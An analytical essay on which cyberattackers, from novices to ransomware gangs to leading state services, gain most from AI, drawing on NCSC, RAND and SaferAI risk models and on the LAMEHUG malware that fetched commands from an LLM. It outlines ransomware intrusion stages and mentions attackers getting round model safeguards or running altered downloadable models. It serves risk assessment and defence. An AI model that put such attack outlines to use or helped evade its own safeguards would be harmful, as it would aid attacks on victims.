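# Which attackers gain most from AI, and who knows what they could already do

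## How a computer intrusion works and how attackers are ranked

Artificial intelligence (AI) helps people break into computers. On one view, it helps organised criminals and less well-funded state groups most, and the most capable state hacking services least, because those services can already do most of what it offers. Intelligence agencies know best what the leading state services could do without AI. Incident responders, the specialists victims call in to investigate and end an intrusion, know best what the criminals could do without it, so judging how dangerous a new AI model is may depend on their knowledge.

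An attacker's gain from an AI system is measured against a baseline, which is what a group of attackers achieves without that system. Uplift is the change from the baseline once the group uses the system. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter baseline, attackers who make little or no use of any AI, and estimates uplift from there for nine kinds of attack. Such attackers may now be hard to find. In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the defensive arm of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, judged that attackers of every type, skilled and unskilled, were already using AI to some degree.

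### One ransomware attack from start to finish

Ransomware attackers extort victims by locking their data, stealing it, or both. Suppose a mid-sized manufacturer runs its own email server and is a few months behind on updates. *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem* (2023), a white paper by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the National Crime Agency (NCA), which fights organised crime, describes the path of an attack on such a firm.

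The attack begins with reconnaissance, the search for a way in. A spy service may pick a target and then study it. Ransomware criminals mostly scan the internet for business equipment with a known flaw, then work out which of the owners could pay. The manufacturer's server turns up in such a scan, along with many others. Microsoft had fixes available for its Exchange email servers in mid-February 2023, and from June about a tenth of the servers still lacked them. Criminals can exploit such delays because they study a fix to learn what it repairs, and in most cases working attack code is on criminal forums within a week of the release.

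Initial access is the attacker's first foothold inside the victim's network. Here the attacker gets in through the unpatched server, but could as easily have used a password stolen from another site where an employee had also used it, or phishing, which means sending a message that tricks its reader into giving up a password or opening a malicious file. None of these methods takes great skill. The NCSC and NCA attribute most ransomware incidents to poor upkeep, such as unpatched devices and logins that ask only for a password, and say that fixing these problems would interrupt most attacks.

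A single email server is seldom worth a ransom, so the intruders move from it to other computers on the network, collecting passwords and administrator rights along the way. Specialists call this stage lateral movement. When the intruders reach the file servers, they copy out files the firm would hate to see published, such as contracts, payroll and customer records, a step known as exfiltration. After that they run the ransomware, which encrypts the firm's files, and many victims learn of the intrusion only then.

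The gang then demands payment by a short deadline and threatens to publish the stolen files. Some gangs skip the encryption and rely on the threat alone. They choose their method according to the victim, locking the systems of a logistics company that cannot operate without its data, and threatening to release a healthcare provider's patient records. Few victims pay, but if the manufacturer does, it pays in cryptocurrency. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noted in its account of the white paper that the gang's last job is to convert the payment into cash.

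Specialists often divide this sequence into more steps. For instance, Murray and colleagues describe attacks with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour with fourteen headings.

The story so far has one set of intruders, but in practice several parties may have shared the work. Whoever found the manufacturer's server may have meant only to sell access to it, as initial access brokers do. The buyer is often an affiliate, a criminal who carries out the intrusion with ransomware that an operator develops and offers as a service. According to *Organised Cybercrime*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, operators recruit affiliates, who work for a cut of the profits, and other specialists launder the proceeds. The National Crime Agency sorts the supporting trade into five pillars, including infrastructure, financial services and initial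 access.

Some of these businesses are large. EvilCorp, a Russian-speaking group, ran offices and gave its staff salaries, sick pay and holidays. Hive, a ransomware service that British, American and German police shut down, extorted more than $100 million in two years. Sanctions and indictments have since pushed big groups to rely more on the open market, partly to distance themselves from their names. The NCSC and NCA conclude that investigators often cannot attribute an incident to a single actor.

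This division of labour complicates the baseline, because what a criminal can do without AI depends on what he can buy. An affiliate who can't write ransomware already has it, so an AI model that writes some for him adds little. But a model that helps access sellers find footholds faster could help everyone who buys from them, including people who never use the model.

Attackers broke into the manufacturer through a flaw that already had a fix. A zero-day is a software flaw that has no fix when attackers use it, so prompt updating gives no protection. Finding one is expensive, and the NCSC and NCA point out that criminals don't need to when they can reach so many unpatched devices. Those who want attack code buy it from other criminals or adapt what they find on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. One exception is the gang Cl0p, which exploited zero-days in three file-transfer products,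 Accellion, GoAnywhere and MOVEit. The white paper links its use of zero-days to a large spike in its victims in 2023.

### Three ways of ranking attackers

*Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), a report by the Defense Science Board, divides attackers by what they can do with software flaws. The board, a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, described six tiers in three pairs.

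Attackers in Tiers I and II mainly exploit flaws that are already public. Those in Tier I run code that others wrote, while those in Tier II can build their own tools. Attackers in Tiers III and IV discover new flaws. Tier IV differs from Tier III mostly in scale, as it consists of large, organised, well-funded criminal or state teams. Tiers V and VI contain only states, which can create flaws in otherwise well-protected products. A Tier V state tampers with software or hardware during design, manufacture or delivery. A Tier VI state also uses spies, bribery, blackmail and physical access, and can run many such operations at once. The board believed that only a few countries had reached Tier V or VI, and named the United States, China and Russia as examples.

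Its example of top-tier work was decades old. Between 1976 and 1984, sixteen IBM typewriters with a Soviet device inside reached the US embassy in Moscow and the US mission in Leningrad. The device transmitted nearly every keystroke to a nearby listening post. A partner intelligence service tipped off the Americans, but about 25 engineers at the National Security Agency still had to search for the device with X-rays, working six days a week.

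RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues, ranked by resources instead. RAND is an American research institute, and its authors wanted to know what it would take to protect an AI company's models from theft. They interviewed 32 experts and set out five steps of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, each of which specifies people, time and money:

- OC1 is roughly one person with limited professional expertise, several days and up to $1,000.
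- OC2 is one broadly capable person, several weeks and up to $10,000.
- OC3 is ten experienced professionals, several months and up to $1 million, with major attack infrastructure already in place.
- OC4 is a hundred people with varied professions, a year and up to $10 million, with help that only a state can give, such as legal cover and the interception of communications.
- OC5 is a thousand people whose expertise runs years ahead of the public state of the art, several years and up to $1 billion.

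The budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. The upper levels are also less certain, because RAND's experts agreed far less about which methods of attack were feasible at OC4 and OC5 than about which were feasible up to OC3.

Other researchers have since adopted the scale. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions in a study of how AI companies could protect their research secrets. Murray and colleagues use the OC levels to label attack scenarios, such as ransomware at OC3.

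The NCSC has the simplest scheme, with three classes. The top class contains highly capable states, which are skilled in both AI and hacking and have ample resources. The middle class contains capable states, companies that sell to states, and organised crime groups, all skilled in hacking but with somewhat limited resources. The bottom class contains less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals and hacktivists (who hack for a political cause), all with novice skills and limited resources. The NCSC drew up these classes to rate how much AI would help each at successive stages of an intrusion.

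"Top", "middle" and "low" are convenient names for the three classes, and the two older and newer scales line up with them roughly like this:

| Tier | Defense Science Board | RAND | NCSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Tiers V and VI | OC5, and OC4 when a leading service runs it | Highly capable states |
| Middle | Tiers III and IV | OC3, and OC4 when a lesser state group runs it | Capable states, companies selling to states, organised crime groups |
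| Low | Tiers I and II | OC1 and OC2 | Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists |

The three rankings match only loosely, because the board looked at what attackers do with flaws, RAND at the resources an operation uses, and the NCSC at who the attackers are. A well-organised ransomware gang that buys attack code for public flaws would be in Tier I judged by technique alone and in Tier IV judged by organisation alone. RAND places many world-renowned criminal groups at OC3, alongside disgruntled employees who have a login but no budget or team. It grouped them because a company must invest about as much to keep out one as the other, but they have almost nothing in common that matters for a judgement about AI.

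### Attackers who fit no tier neatly

North Korean state hackers steal money, so their motives resemble those of a criminal gang. The North Koreans who take remote IT jobs abroad under false names strengthen the resemblance. *Cyber Actors Defy Simple Labels*, a commentary from the security firm TorchStone Global, uses the country's open reliance on cybercrime to argue that "state actor" and "criminal" are poor categories. But these hackers have far more resources than an ordinary gang. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends 10 to 20 percent of its military budget, or around $400 million to $800 million, on cyber operations. That would pay for hundreds of operations at OC3, but even the upper figure is less than the $1 billion that RAND allows for a single operation at OC5. The hackers therefore belong near the top of the middle tier, regardless of their motive.

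Motive does matter when counting intrusions. According to Google, its incident-response business Mandiant dealt in 2024 with almost four times as many intrusions by financially motivated attackers as by state-backed ones. North Korean thefts are both financially motivated and state-backed, so such a ratio depends partly on how they are classified.

Contractors and criminals who work for a state pose another problem, since they may be using capabilities they could never have built themselves. The Defense Science Board warned that states could employ proxies, which would give middle-tier groups access to higher-tier capabilities, and that this was more likely in countries without a firm line between the state and private business. TorchStone Global's commentary describes the work of Chinese government employees as very hard to separate from that of criminal hackers and hacktivists. RUSI's *Why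 Biasing Advanced Persistent Threats over Cybercrime is a Security Risk* states that criminals now have money and techniques that people once thought exclusive to government intelligence, and that some have worked with state intelligence on the side.

How much this should change the tiers depends on how common it is. Russian-language gangs are behind most high-profile cybercrime against Britain. In the NCSC and NCA paper, the crime agency says that some of them have links with the Russian state, but thinks it highly likely that in most cases the state merely tolerates them. Toleration doesn't give a gang a state's resources, so its baseline is still that of the middle tier.

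Companies that sell intrusion tools belong in the middle tier of the NCSC's scheme, but their customers may belong in a different one. A government with few hackers of its own can buy tools that it could not have built, and its baseline then includes them. If AI makes the supplier more productive, some of the benefit reaches the customer, even if the customer has never used AI for hacking.

Attackers can also buy tools cheaply. In 2013 the Defense Science Board found attack toolkits on sale for between $40 and $4,000, which an OC2 operation can afford and an OC1 often can. The security technologist Bruce Schneier argues in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, July 2026) that software has separated what people can do from what they know how to do. He recalls the "script kiddies", hackers who understood little about computers and ran tools written by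 others. He thinks AI is widening the gap faster. An affiliate who rents ransomware has the skill of the low tier but, while he rents it, some of the ability of the middle tier.

Ability is the better basis for ranking attackers, because it determines the damage they can do. Ability also costs money to acquire. In RAND's example, an analyst estimates that it costs $500,000 to buy or develop a way of running code through a flaw in the Chrome browser, which is within an OC3 budget but far beyond an OC2 one. This price is misleading for the most capable attackers, however, because states that have already built up a stock of such tools can use them many times, and each further attack costs them much less than the market price.

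RAND's scale ranks operations rather than actors, which makes most of these puzzles easier to resolve. The category titles mention actors, but RAND calls them intuitive examples, and the definitions take precedence. An untargeted or low-priority attack by a capable gang counts as OC2, and an experienced hacker's indiscriminate attack on the whole internet counts as OC1. The leading cyber powers can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations they give the highest priority.

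States have reasons to use less than their best techniques. The Defense Science Board observed that higher-tier attackers use the least sophisticated technique that will do the job, and that they hide among the mass of cruder activity to avoid exposing their better methods. Crude methods often suffice. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged that attackers at every level down to OC1 could feasibly exploit exposed passwords and misconfigured systems or use social engineering (manipulating people into giving access), since such methods succeed mainly through defenders' mistakes. An investigator who finds that intruders came in with a leaked password therefore learns very little about who they were.

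Rating operations also lets us judge the claim that top services gain least from AI separately for their most advanced work and their routine work. The claim is most plausible for OC5 operations, where a service brings expertise years ahead of anything public and an AI model trained largely on public material can add little. Much of the routine work may resemble a competent gang's, with the same scanning, stolen passwords and large numbers of copied files to read. AI could save a service as much labour on that work as it saves a gang.

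## How to measure AI uplift, and why the measure changes the ranking

Suppose an AI model saves a state hacking service and a ransomware gang a thousand hours of work each. The service spends the time reading more stolen files, and the gang spends it attacking more firms. Which gained more depends on whether we measure hours saved, break-ins or damage. It also depends on what each could do beforehand and which AI systems each already had.

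### Success rate, volume and reach

Murray and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uplift. Efficacy uplift is the chance that an attack succeeds with AI, divided by the chance without it. If a gang breaks into 5 of every 100 firms it attacks, and AI raises that to 10, its efficacy uplift is 2. Volume uplift is the number of attacks per year with AI, divided by the number without it. The number of attacks is the number of attackers times the attempts each makes. If 100 gangs make 100 attempts each per year, and AI draws in 20 more gangs and lets every gang make 150 attempts, the yearly total rises from 10,000 to 18,000, a volume uplift of 1.8.

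Target uplift is the ability to attack larger, richer and better-defended victims, and no simple equation measures it. Murray and colleagues looked for it by modelling the same kind of attacker against a small target and a large one, and checking whether more attackers attacked the large one as AI improved. A gang that moves to larger targets may well succeed less often. If it used to break into one in twenty of the dental practices it attacked and now breaks into one in fifty hospitals, its efficacy uplift is 0.4, but it probably does far more damage than before.

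Relative uplift is also no use when AI lets novices carry out a kind of attack they have never done. Murray and colleagues give the example of script kiddies who attack the control systems of a uranium processing plant. If none of them tries this today, the baseline is zero, and calculating a growth factor would mean dividing by zero. One can still estimate the added harm, but only by guessing how many would try and how often they would succeed.

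*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), makes a simpler division between capability uplift, where better skills let more people mount sophisticated attacks, and throughput uplift, where attacks become faster and more numerous. The researchers are mainly concerned that AI could reduce the time, labour, expertise and money needed for stages of an attack that used to be too slow, expensive or difficult for most attackers. They propose to track these costs as economists track inflation, by estimating them for each stage of a basket of typical attacks.

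Measuring savings as a share of the budget makes poor attackers appear to gain most. A $5,000 saving is half the budget of an OC2 operation on RAND's scale, and only half a percent of an OC3 operation's. But a saving matters only if cost was limiting the attacker. If a gang is short of people to launder its money, cheaper malware won't lead it to attack more firms.

Rodriguez and colleagues also tested a model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 12 of their 50 hacking challenges and none of the 12 hardest. They concluded that AI was helping attackers work faster and at a larger scale but had not yet changed what attacks were possible. That was in early 2025, and models have improved so much since that the result is now mainly of historical interest.

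### What the attacker would have used instead

An uplift figure means little unless the reader knows what the model is compared with. Suppose, for illustration, that a middle tier of attackers would cause $1 billion of damage a year with no AI, $1.2 billion with freely downloadable models, $1.4 billion with the best AI already on sale, and $1.5 billion with a new model. Compared with no AI, the new model's uplift is 1.5, or $500 million of added damage a year. Compared with downloadable models, it is 1.25, or $300 million. Compared with the best AI already on sale, it is about 1.07, or $100 million.

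These figures are all correct but suit different purposes. An insurer measuring how AI as a whole has affected crime needs the no-AI baseline. A company deciding whether to release a model needs the baseline of AI already on sale, because attackers will still have its rivals' models even if it withholds its own. The downloadable baseline matters to anyone considering stricter controls, because nobody can recall a model that people have copied to their own computers. In the example, controls on all other AI could therefore prevent at most $300 million.

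Changing the baseline can also change the order of the tiers. Novices may have got most of their benefit from the first chatbots that wrote fluent phishing emails. That benefit counts toward a new model's uplift if the baseline is no AI, but not if the baseline is the AI already on sale. With the second baseline, attackers who need help with harder tasks may rank above novices.

Attackers in different tiers also have access to different AI. In January 2024 the NCSC saw a realistic possibility that highly capable states had enough malware to train their own model to produce malware that could evade security filters. A novice is more likely to use a commercial model and to stop when it refuses. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers can use all of a model's dangerous abilities, either by getting round its safeguards or by running an altered downloadable model. A skilled gang can probably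 do this more reliably than a novice, so the assumption may exaggerate what the low tier gains.

Murray and colleagues' no-AI baseline allows attackers some AI, as long as it cannot solve even the easiest of the study's test tasks. They defend this by pointing out that most of their data come from the previous two or three years, when AI was weak at hacking. As late as May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved only 12.5 percent of the tasks in Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions. But some of their ransomware figures come from surveys published in 2025, and the NCSC says attackers of every type were using AI well before that. If AI was already helping those attackers, the baseline is a little too high and the study slightly underestimates uplift.

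### From uplift to harm

To compare tiers one needs a common unit. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, adapt a standard formula from risk analysis and express harm in dollars a year:

> yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

Volume uplift raises the first two terms and efficacy uplift the third. Target uplift raises the fourth, often at some cost to the third.

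The numbers below are invented to make the arithmetic easy. The growth factor is the number by which AI multiplies each tier's harm.

| Tier | Actors | Attempts per actor | Chance of success | Damage per success | Yearly harm | Growth factor | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% | $5,000 | $0.5 million | 10 | $4.5 million |
| Middle | 100 | 100 | 5% | $2 million | $1 billion | 1.5 | $500 million |
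| Top | 10 | 20 | 40% | $25 million | $2 billion | 1.1 | $200 million |

The low tier makes 100,000 attempts a year, of which 100 succeed, and each success does little damage. The middle tier makes 10,000 attempts, of which 500 succeed. The top tier succeeds only 80 times, but against targets worth far more.

The low tier has by far the largest relative uplift, the middle tier adds the most harm, and the top tier still does the most harm overall, at $2.2 billion. Which attackers gain most from AI therefore depends on the measure. The view that organised criminals and mid-level state groups gain most is plausible if it refers to added harm, but false in this example if it refers to relative uplift. The top tier gains least in relative terms, yet adds more than forty times as much harm as the low tier.

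The ranking depends on the invented figures. The low tier's harm would have to grow about a thousandfold to match what the middle tier adds, but the top tier would overtake the middle if its factor were 1.3 instead of 1.1, and an estimate could easily be off by that much.

Measuring relative uplift also almost guarantees that weak attackers appear to gain most. A chance of success cannot exceed 100 percent, so the top tier's 40 percent can grow at most 2.5 times, while the middle tier's 5 percent could grow 20 times and the low tier's 0.1 percent a thousandfold. The number of attempts has no such ceiling, so if the top tier gains much from AI, it may be by running more operations.

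The dollar figure for damage is the weakest term for the top tier. A ransomware victim can add up its ransom, lost business and repairs, but nobody has a good price for stolen missile designs. Murray and colleagues use dollars for every scenario to keep them comparable, while acknowledging that cyberattacks also cause psychological harm, physical harm and deaths. They add that rare catastrophes may account for much of the expected damage, and that experts find it hard to factor these into an average. If one successful attack on a power grid costs more than a thousand ordinary attacks combined, the ranking may depend on an event that has not yet happened.

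### The NCSC's forecast by tier and function

The NCSC's January 2024 assessment rates uplift in words, but the formula needs numbers. The agency forecast how much AI would improve attackers' abilities over the following two years, rating each tier of attacker in five functions. From lowest to highest, the ratings are "minimal uplift", "moderate uplift", "uplift" and "significant uplift", so "uplift" alone ranks above "moderate uplift".

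| Function | Top tier | Middle tier | Low tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate | Moderate | Plain |
| Social engineering (including phishing) and passwords | Plain | Plain | Significant (from low base) |
| Tools, such as malware and exploits | Realistic possibility | Minimal | Moderate (from low base) |
| Lateral movement | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Exfiltration | Plain | Plain | Plain |

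All three tiers have the same rating only for exfiltration. The NCSC expected AI to summarise data quickly and so help any attacker pick out the files worth stealing.

In reconnaissance and social engineering, the low tier's uplift is one step higher than the other tiers'. The NCSC attributes this in social engineering to AI's ability to hold a convincing exchange with a victim and write lures without the spelling and grammar mistakes that often give phishing away. A service that employs fluent speakers of the victim's language gains less from this than a lone criminal who writes it badly.

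The order reverses for lateral movement, where the top and middle tiers get minimal uplift and the low tier gets none. The NCSC thought this work would still need human expertise in the near term, so AI could only make people who were already skilled at it more efficient.

Tools are the only function in which all three tiers differ. For the top tier, the cell gives a likelihood, "realistic possibility", instead of an amount. The phrase is a set term on British intelligence assessors' probability scale, and here it reflects the chance that leading states could train a model on their own malware. The middle tier has minimal uplift and the low tier moderate uplift. This is hard to reconcile with the accompanying text, in which the NCSC judged that any limited uplift in developing malware and exploits would very probably go to attackers who were already capable. One possible explanation is that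 novices would buy better tools, since the NCSC thought it almost certain that capable groups would sell AI-enabled tools to anyone willing to pay. Another is that even crude malware is an improvement for someone who could write none.

The phrase "from low base" appears in two cells, both for the low tier. It means that the rating describes a change, not the level reached. For example, a novice's phishing emails might fool one reader in a thousand, and a gang's might fool fifty. If AI raises the novice's rate to five in a thousand and the gang's to fifty-five, the novice's rate has grown fivefold and the gang's by only a tenth. The novice's relative uplift is far larger, but the gang has gained five extra victims per thousand emails and the novice only four.

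A low success rate at one stage of an attack also limits how much an improvement at another stage can help. If a novice gets a foothold in 10 percent of attempts but can then move through the network in only 1 percent of those cases, he succeeds once in a thousand attempts. Quadrupling his chance of a foothold raises this to four in a thousand. Accordingly, the NCSC expected the low tier to compromise more devices and accounts, but did not predict that novices would complete many more large intrusions by themselves. It did expect the extra access to add to the ransomware threat, which fits a market where criminals sell footholds to each other.

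The middle tier does not gain most in this table. Its rating is never higher than those of both other tiers, and it differs from the top tier only in tools, where its uplift is minimal. The NCSC also considered highly capable states almost certainly the best placed to use AI in advanced operations, because they have the expertise, money and data, which counts against the view that the top tier gains least. But the table covers only ability, and a small gain in ability can do great harm when a group already attacks often and successfully. The NCSC's forecasts assumed no major breakthrough in AI. The period they covered has now ended, so they can be used to test what an intelligence agency knows.

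### SaferAI's nine risk models

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues, several of them at the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, tried to put numbers into the formula. Their nine models cover every level of RAND's scale.

| Scenario | Attack | Total harm with 2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 phishing | An amateur alters a genuine invoice so that a small firm pays into the wrong account | Up (largest rise) |
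| OC2 data breach | One to three people buy stolen passwords, copy private data and extort the owner | Up |
| OC2 access broker | A very small group steals passwords through phishing and sells them | Up |
| OC3 denial of service | A syndicate floods a bank or online business with traffic, sometimes for ransom | Up |
| OC3 ransomware, small firm | About ten people exploit a known flaw, then steal and encrypt data | Up |
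| OC3 ransomware, large firm | The same, against a company with revenue of $250 million or more | Down |
| OC4 sabotage, small target | A state group cuts power at a regional electricity company | Up |
| OC4 sabotage, large target | The same, against a company serving several US states | Up |
| OC5 espionage | A leading state steals designs from a weapons maker, using malware that rewrites itself | Down |

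Harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios. However, Murray and colleagues left out scenarios in which they expected AI to make a negligible difference, so the nine are not a sample of all cyberattacks. The OC4 scenarios also span two tiers, since their historical examples range from a Russian military hacking unit to groups linked to Iran and North Korea.

The baseline in the model of ransomware against small firms starts with eight ransomware services. The model assumes 150 affiliates for each of the three largest and 50 for each of the rest, which gives 700, and it treats 200 of these as gangs of about ten people. It then assumes that 40 percent of the gangs went after firms of the right size, that 40 percent of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29 percent of the gangs still left broke in through a software flaw. That leaves about ten gangs, with a plausible range from 1 to 40.

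They had three estimates of how many attacks each gang attempts a year: about 150 based on available staff time, 350 based on past victim counts, and 400 if the gang wanted one ransom a month. They settled on 200. Each attempt has to get through nine steps, each with a 50 to 90 percent chance of success, which gives an overall chance of 6.4 percent. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery, since only about 30 percent of victims pay a ransom. For 10 gangs, the total is 10 × 200 × 6.4% × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

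Some of these inputs are very uncertain. The estimate of 350 attempts relies largely on counts of victims per affiliate. Murray and colleagues treat these as victims per person and multiply them by ten for a gang of ten, even though they define an affiliate as the whole gang. Without the multiplication, the same counts suggest about 35 attempts a year. Murray and colleagues gave the 350 less weight than the 150, and they acknowledge that these inputs are hard to estimate because attackers rarely reveal their failures, victims often stay silent, and nobody can count undetected intrusions.

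Nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists approached agreed to estimate uplift in a Delphi study, in which experts give separate estimates, discuss them and then estimate again. They considered AI systems of increasing ability, each defined by the hardest task it could solve in Cybench or in BountyBench, a collection of real software flaws from schemes that pay people to report them. Even with only five tasks from each benchmark, each expert had to make 50 estimates, so the study covered only one scenario, ransomware against small firms.

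For the other eight, Murray and colleagues simulated experts by having Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer in five roles, such as a malware analyst or a former intelligence analyst. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower, and the increase in total harm estimated by the humans was in places more than ten times as large. If the simulated experts underestimate these quantities in every scenario, they will most underrate the scenarios in which AI mainly increases the number of attacks, which could change the order of the tiers.

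The simulated experts estimated fairly small changes at each step of the small-firm scenario. With 2025 AI, the most likely number of gangs rose from 10 to about 12, attempts per gang from 200 to about 215, and the chance of initial access from 60 to about 66 percent. For an AI that could solve every benchmark task, the figures were about 18 gangs, 250 attempts and 77 percent. Multiplying the steps together compounds both the changes and the errors, and with 2025 AI the estimate of total yearly harm runs from about $9 million at the 5th percentile to about $1.7 billion at the 95th.

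Apart from the large rise for OC1 phishing, uplift followed no consistent pattern by level of attacker. In the models, the measures can differ greatly within a single scenario. In the OC2 data breach, AI did not raise the chance of success, but the number of attacks grew so much that total harm rose. In ransomware against large firms, AI raised the chance of success but total harm fell, because the simulated experts expected smaller ransom payments. They thought AI tools would cause friction and could mislead the gang.

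The OC5 espionage result is weak evidence about real espionage, though it seems to support the view that the top tier gains least from AI. Every main factor in that scenario fell with 2025 AI. The simulated experts argued that the tools would get in the way of such skilled attackers, though they admitted that attackers this good could limit the problem. Murray and colleagues trace part of the fall to the statistics. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they take the average to be (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If a baseline estimate has a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a highest of 40, the average is 13.5. If a simulated expert then sees no change and keeps the most likely value at 10, but narrows the range to between 8 and 12, the average drops to 10. When the estimates for attackers, attempts and damage all shrink in this way, estimated harm falls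 by about 60 percent, although nobody believes that the attackers have become worse. Murray and colleagues had described the scenario as one in which AI could give top-tier attackers an even larger advantage.

They found no clear target uplift in ransomware either. As AI improved, more gangs attacked small firms, but the number attacking large ones hardly changed. In the sabotage scenarios, the number of groups attacking large electricity companies grew faster than the number attacking small ones, but successful attacks grew more slowly. The simulated experts thought that 2025 AI could not yet help much with the sophisticated exploits needed against a large grid, but that a system able to solve every benchmark task probably could. If so, the uplift for advanced attackers may come later and more suddenly than the uplift for phishing.

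The human experts' discussion is in some ways more informative than the numbers. Several thought AI would help the weaker OC3 gangs most, since an established gang already knows how to get its code running on a victim's machine. Others replied that the weaker gangs may carry out fewer of the attacks. In the related trade in network access, eight brokers account for 80 percent of the offers, and ransomware operators give the best-defended targets to their best affiliates. So even within one tier, the gangs with the most relative uplift may not be the ones that add the most harm. The experts also disagreed about whether AI would bring in new gangs. Some said the hardest part of becoming an affiliate is getting accepted. LockBit, once the most active ransomware service, asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. A newcomer could reuse old ransomware code and work alone, but victims may not take an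 unknown gang's threats seriously.

The access broker scenario shows that even assigning harm to a tier requires a judgment. The broker's own intrusion does limited damage, and most of the harm comes when a buyer uses the stolen passwords for ransomware. Murray and colleagues included that later harm in the OC2 model, using rough assumptions about how often it occurs. Assigning it to the ransomware gang instead would lower the measured uplift at OC2 and raise it at OC3 for the same attacks.

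Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, and think the results are better suited to comparisons, such as which risks to deal with first. They assumed AI systems from 2025, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 for Cybench and an OpenAI coding tool running o3 for BountyBench. BountyBench scores for newer models were not available, so the estimates probably understated the state of the art even then. The risk models also leave out any new defences that victims might adopt in response, which would reduce the harm.

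In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is too little data on harm caused by AI to check such models properly. But they see an advantage in using numbers instead of words like "significant", because if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly totals barely move, the modelers will know they have to revise it.

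## Whether the most capable state hackers gain least

One argument is that the best state services gain least from AI because they already have so much capability. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn 2025) credits states with large teams, some of the world's most advanced and secret capabilities, and networks of computers through which they can launch attacks and later deny them. RAND's top level of attacker, OC5, also has expertise years ahead of anything public. If a service already employs people to find zero-days, a model that finds them too gives it no new ability.

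Such a service is more often limited by access, secrecy or time. The network it most wants to read may have no connection to the internet, so somebody has to carry a device into the building or recruit an employee. Once inside, the intruders have to stay unnoticed for months or years, and the documents they want may not exist yet. The Soviet operation with the altered typewriters ran for eight years and depended on getting the machines into American diplomatic buildings, so a model that writes good code would have helped very little.

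Commercial models also pose a risk for spies, because the company that runs a model can see its customers' requests. A foreign intelligence service that asked an American model for help hacking a named ministry would reveal its target and some of its methods to the company, which might warn the ministry. The service can keep its best work away from such models, but then it gets no help from them with that work.

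Together, these points form the ceiling argument that a service close to the limit of skill has little left to learn, and that AI does not supply what it still lacks. In *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Jiwon Lim similarly writes that Russia and China use AI for reconnaissance, phishing and influence campaigns, but that this only refines what they could already do.

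### The LAMEHUG malware

The most direct evidence for the ceiling argument is LAMEHUG, malware that the Russian state hacking group Fancy Bear sent to Ukrainian government offices in targeted emails in mid-2025. LAMEHUG carried prewritten AI prompts in place of the commands that spying malware normally carries. It sent the prompts to the model Qwen2.5-Coder through Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and received commands to collect documents and system information from the victim's computer. It ran these commands and sent the results to the attackers.

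CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) found that LAMEHUG was not meaningfully more effective or sophisticated than traditional malware. Its requests to the model were simple, the model's settings made the answers predictable, and the malware had no way to stay on a computer for long. CrowdStrike concluded that Fancy Bear was experimenting, possibly to see whether the design could evade security software that inspects a program's code without running it.

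This supports the ceiling argument less than it seems to. Fancy Bear used the model to write commands that any competent programmer can write, so a criminal gang would probably have gained just as little. Showing that top services gain less would require a case where the same AI helped a weaker group more. Malware also shows only one use of AI. If Fancy Bear's staff use AI in their own offices to translate stolen documents or look for software flaws, they leave nothing for a victim to find. Lim's commentary relies on CrowdStrike's analysis of LAMEHUG, so the two are not independent evidence.

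CrowdStrike, by contrast, thinks it highly likely that advanced attackers will use AI to work faster and more effectively, at scales they could not reach before, and says they have the resources to run attacks with little supervision. It also describes AI helping attackers gain access, which the ceiling argument says AI hardly does. A recruit with the right job history could be more useful than any exploit, and Chinese intelligence services used AI to create credible consulting firms, through which they targeted former US government employees on recruitment sites.

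### Whether AI replaces skill or needs it

Skilled hackers may gain more from AI than the ceiling argument implies. In that argument, AI is a substitute for skill, so people who already have the skill gain little, but some tools work better for skilled users. Suppose a model reports ten possible flaws in a target's systems, of which two are real. An expert can discard most of the false ones before touching the target, while a novice tries all ten and may set off an alarm partway through.

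Schneier writes in *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* that most of today's AI systems can carry out attacks automatically, but that all of them do better with skilled attackers. CrowdStrike reports that less sophisticated attackers often make mistakes with AI output because they cannot recognise its errors. Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, says that freely downloadable models cannot run a whole campaign on request but already speed up expert users' work.

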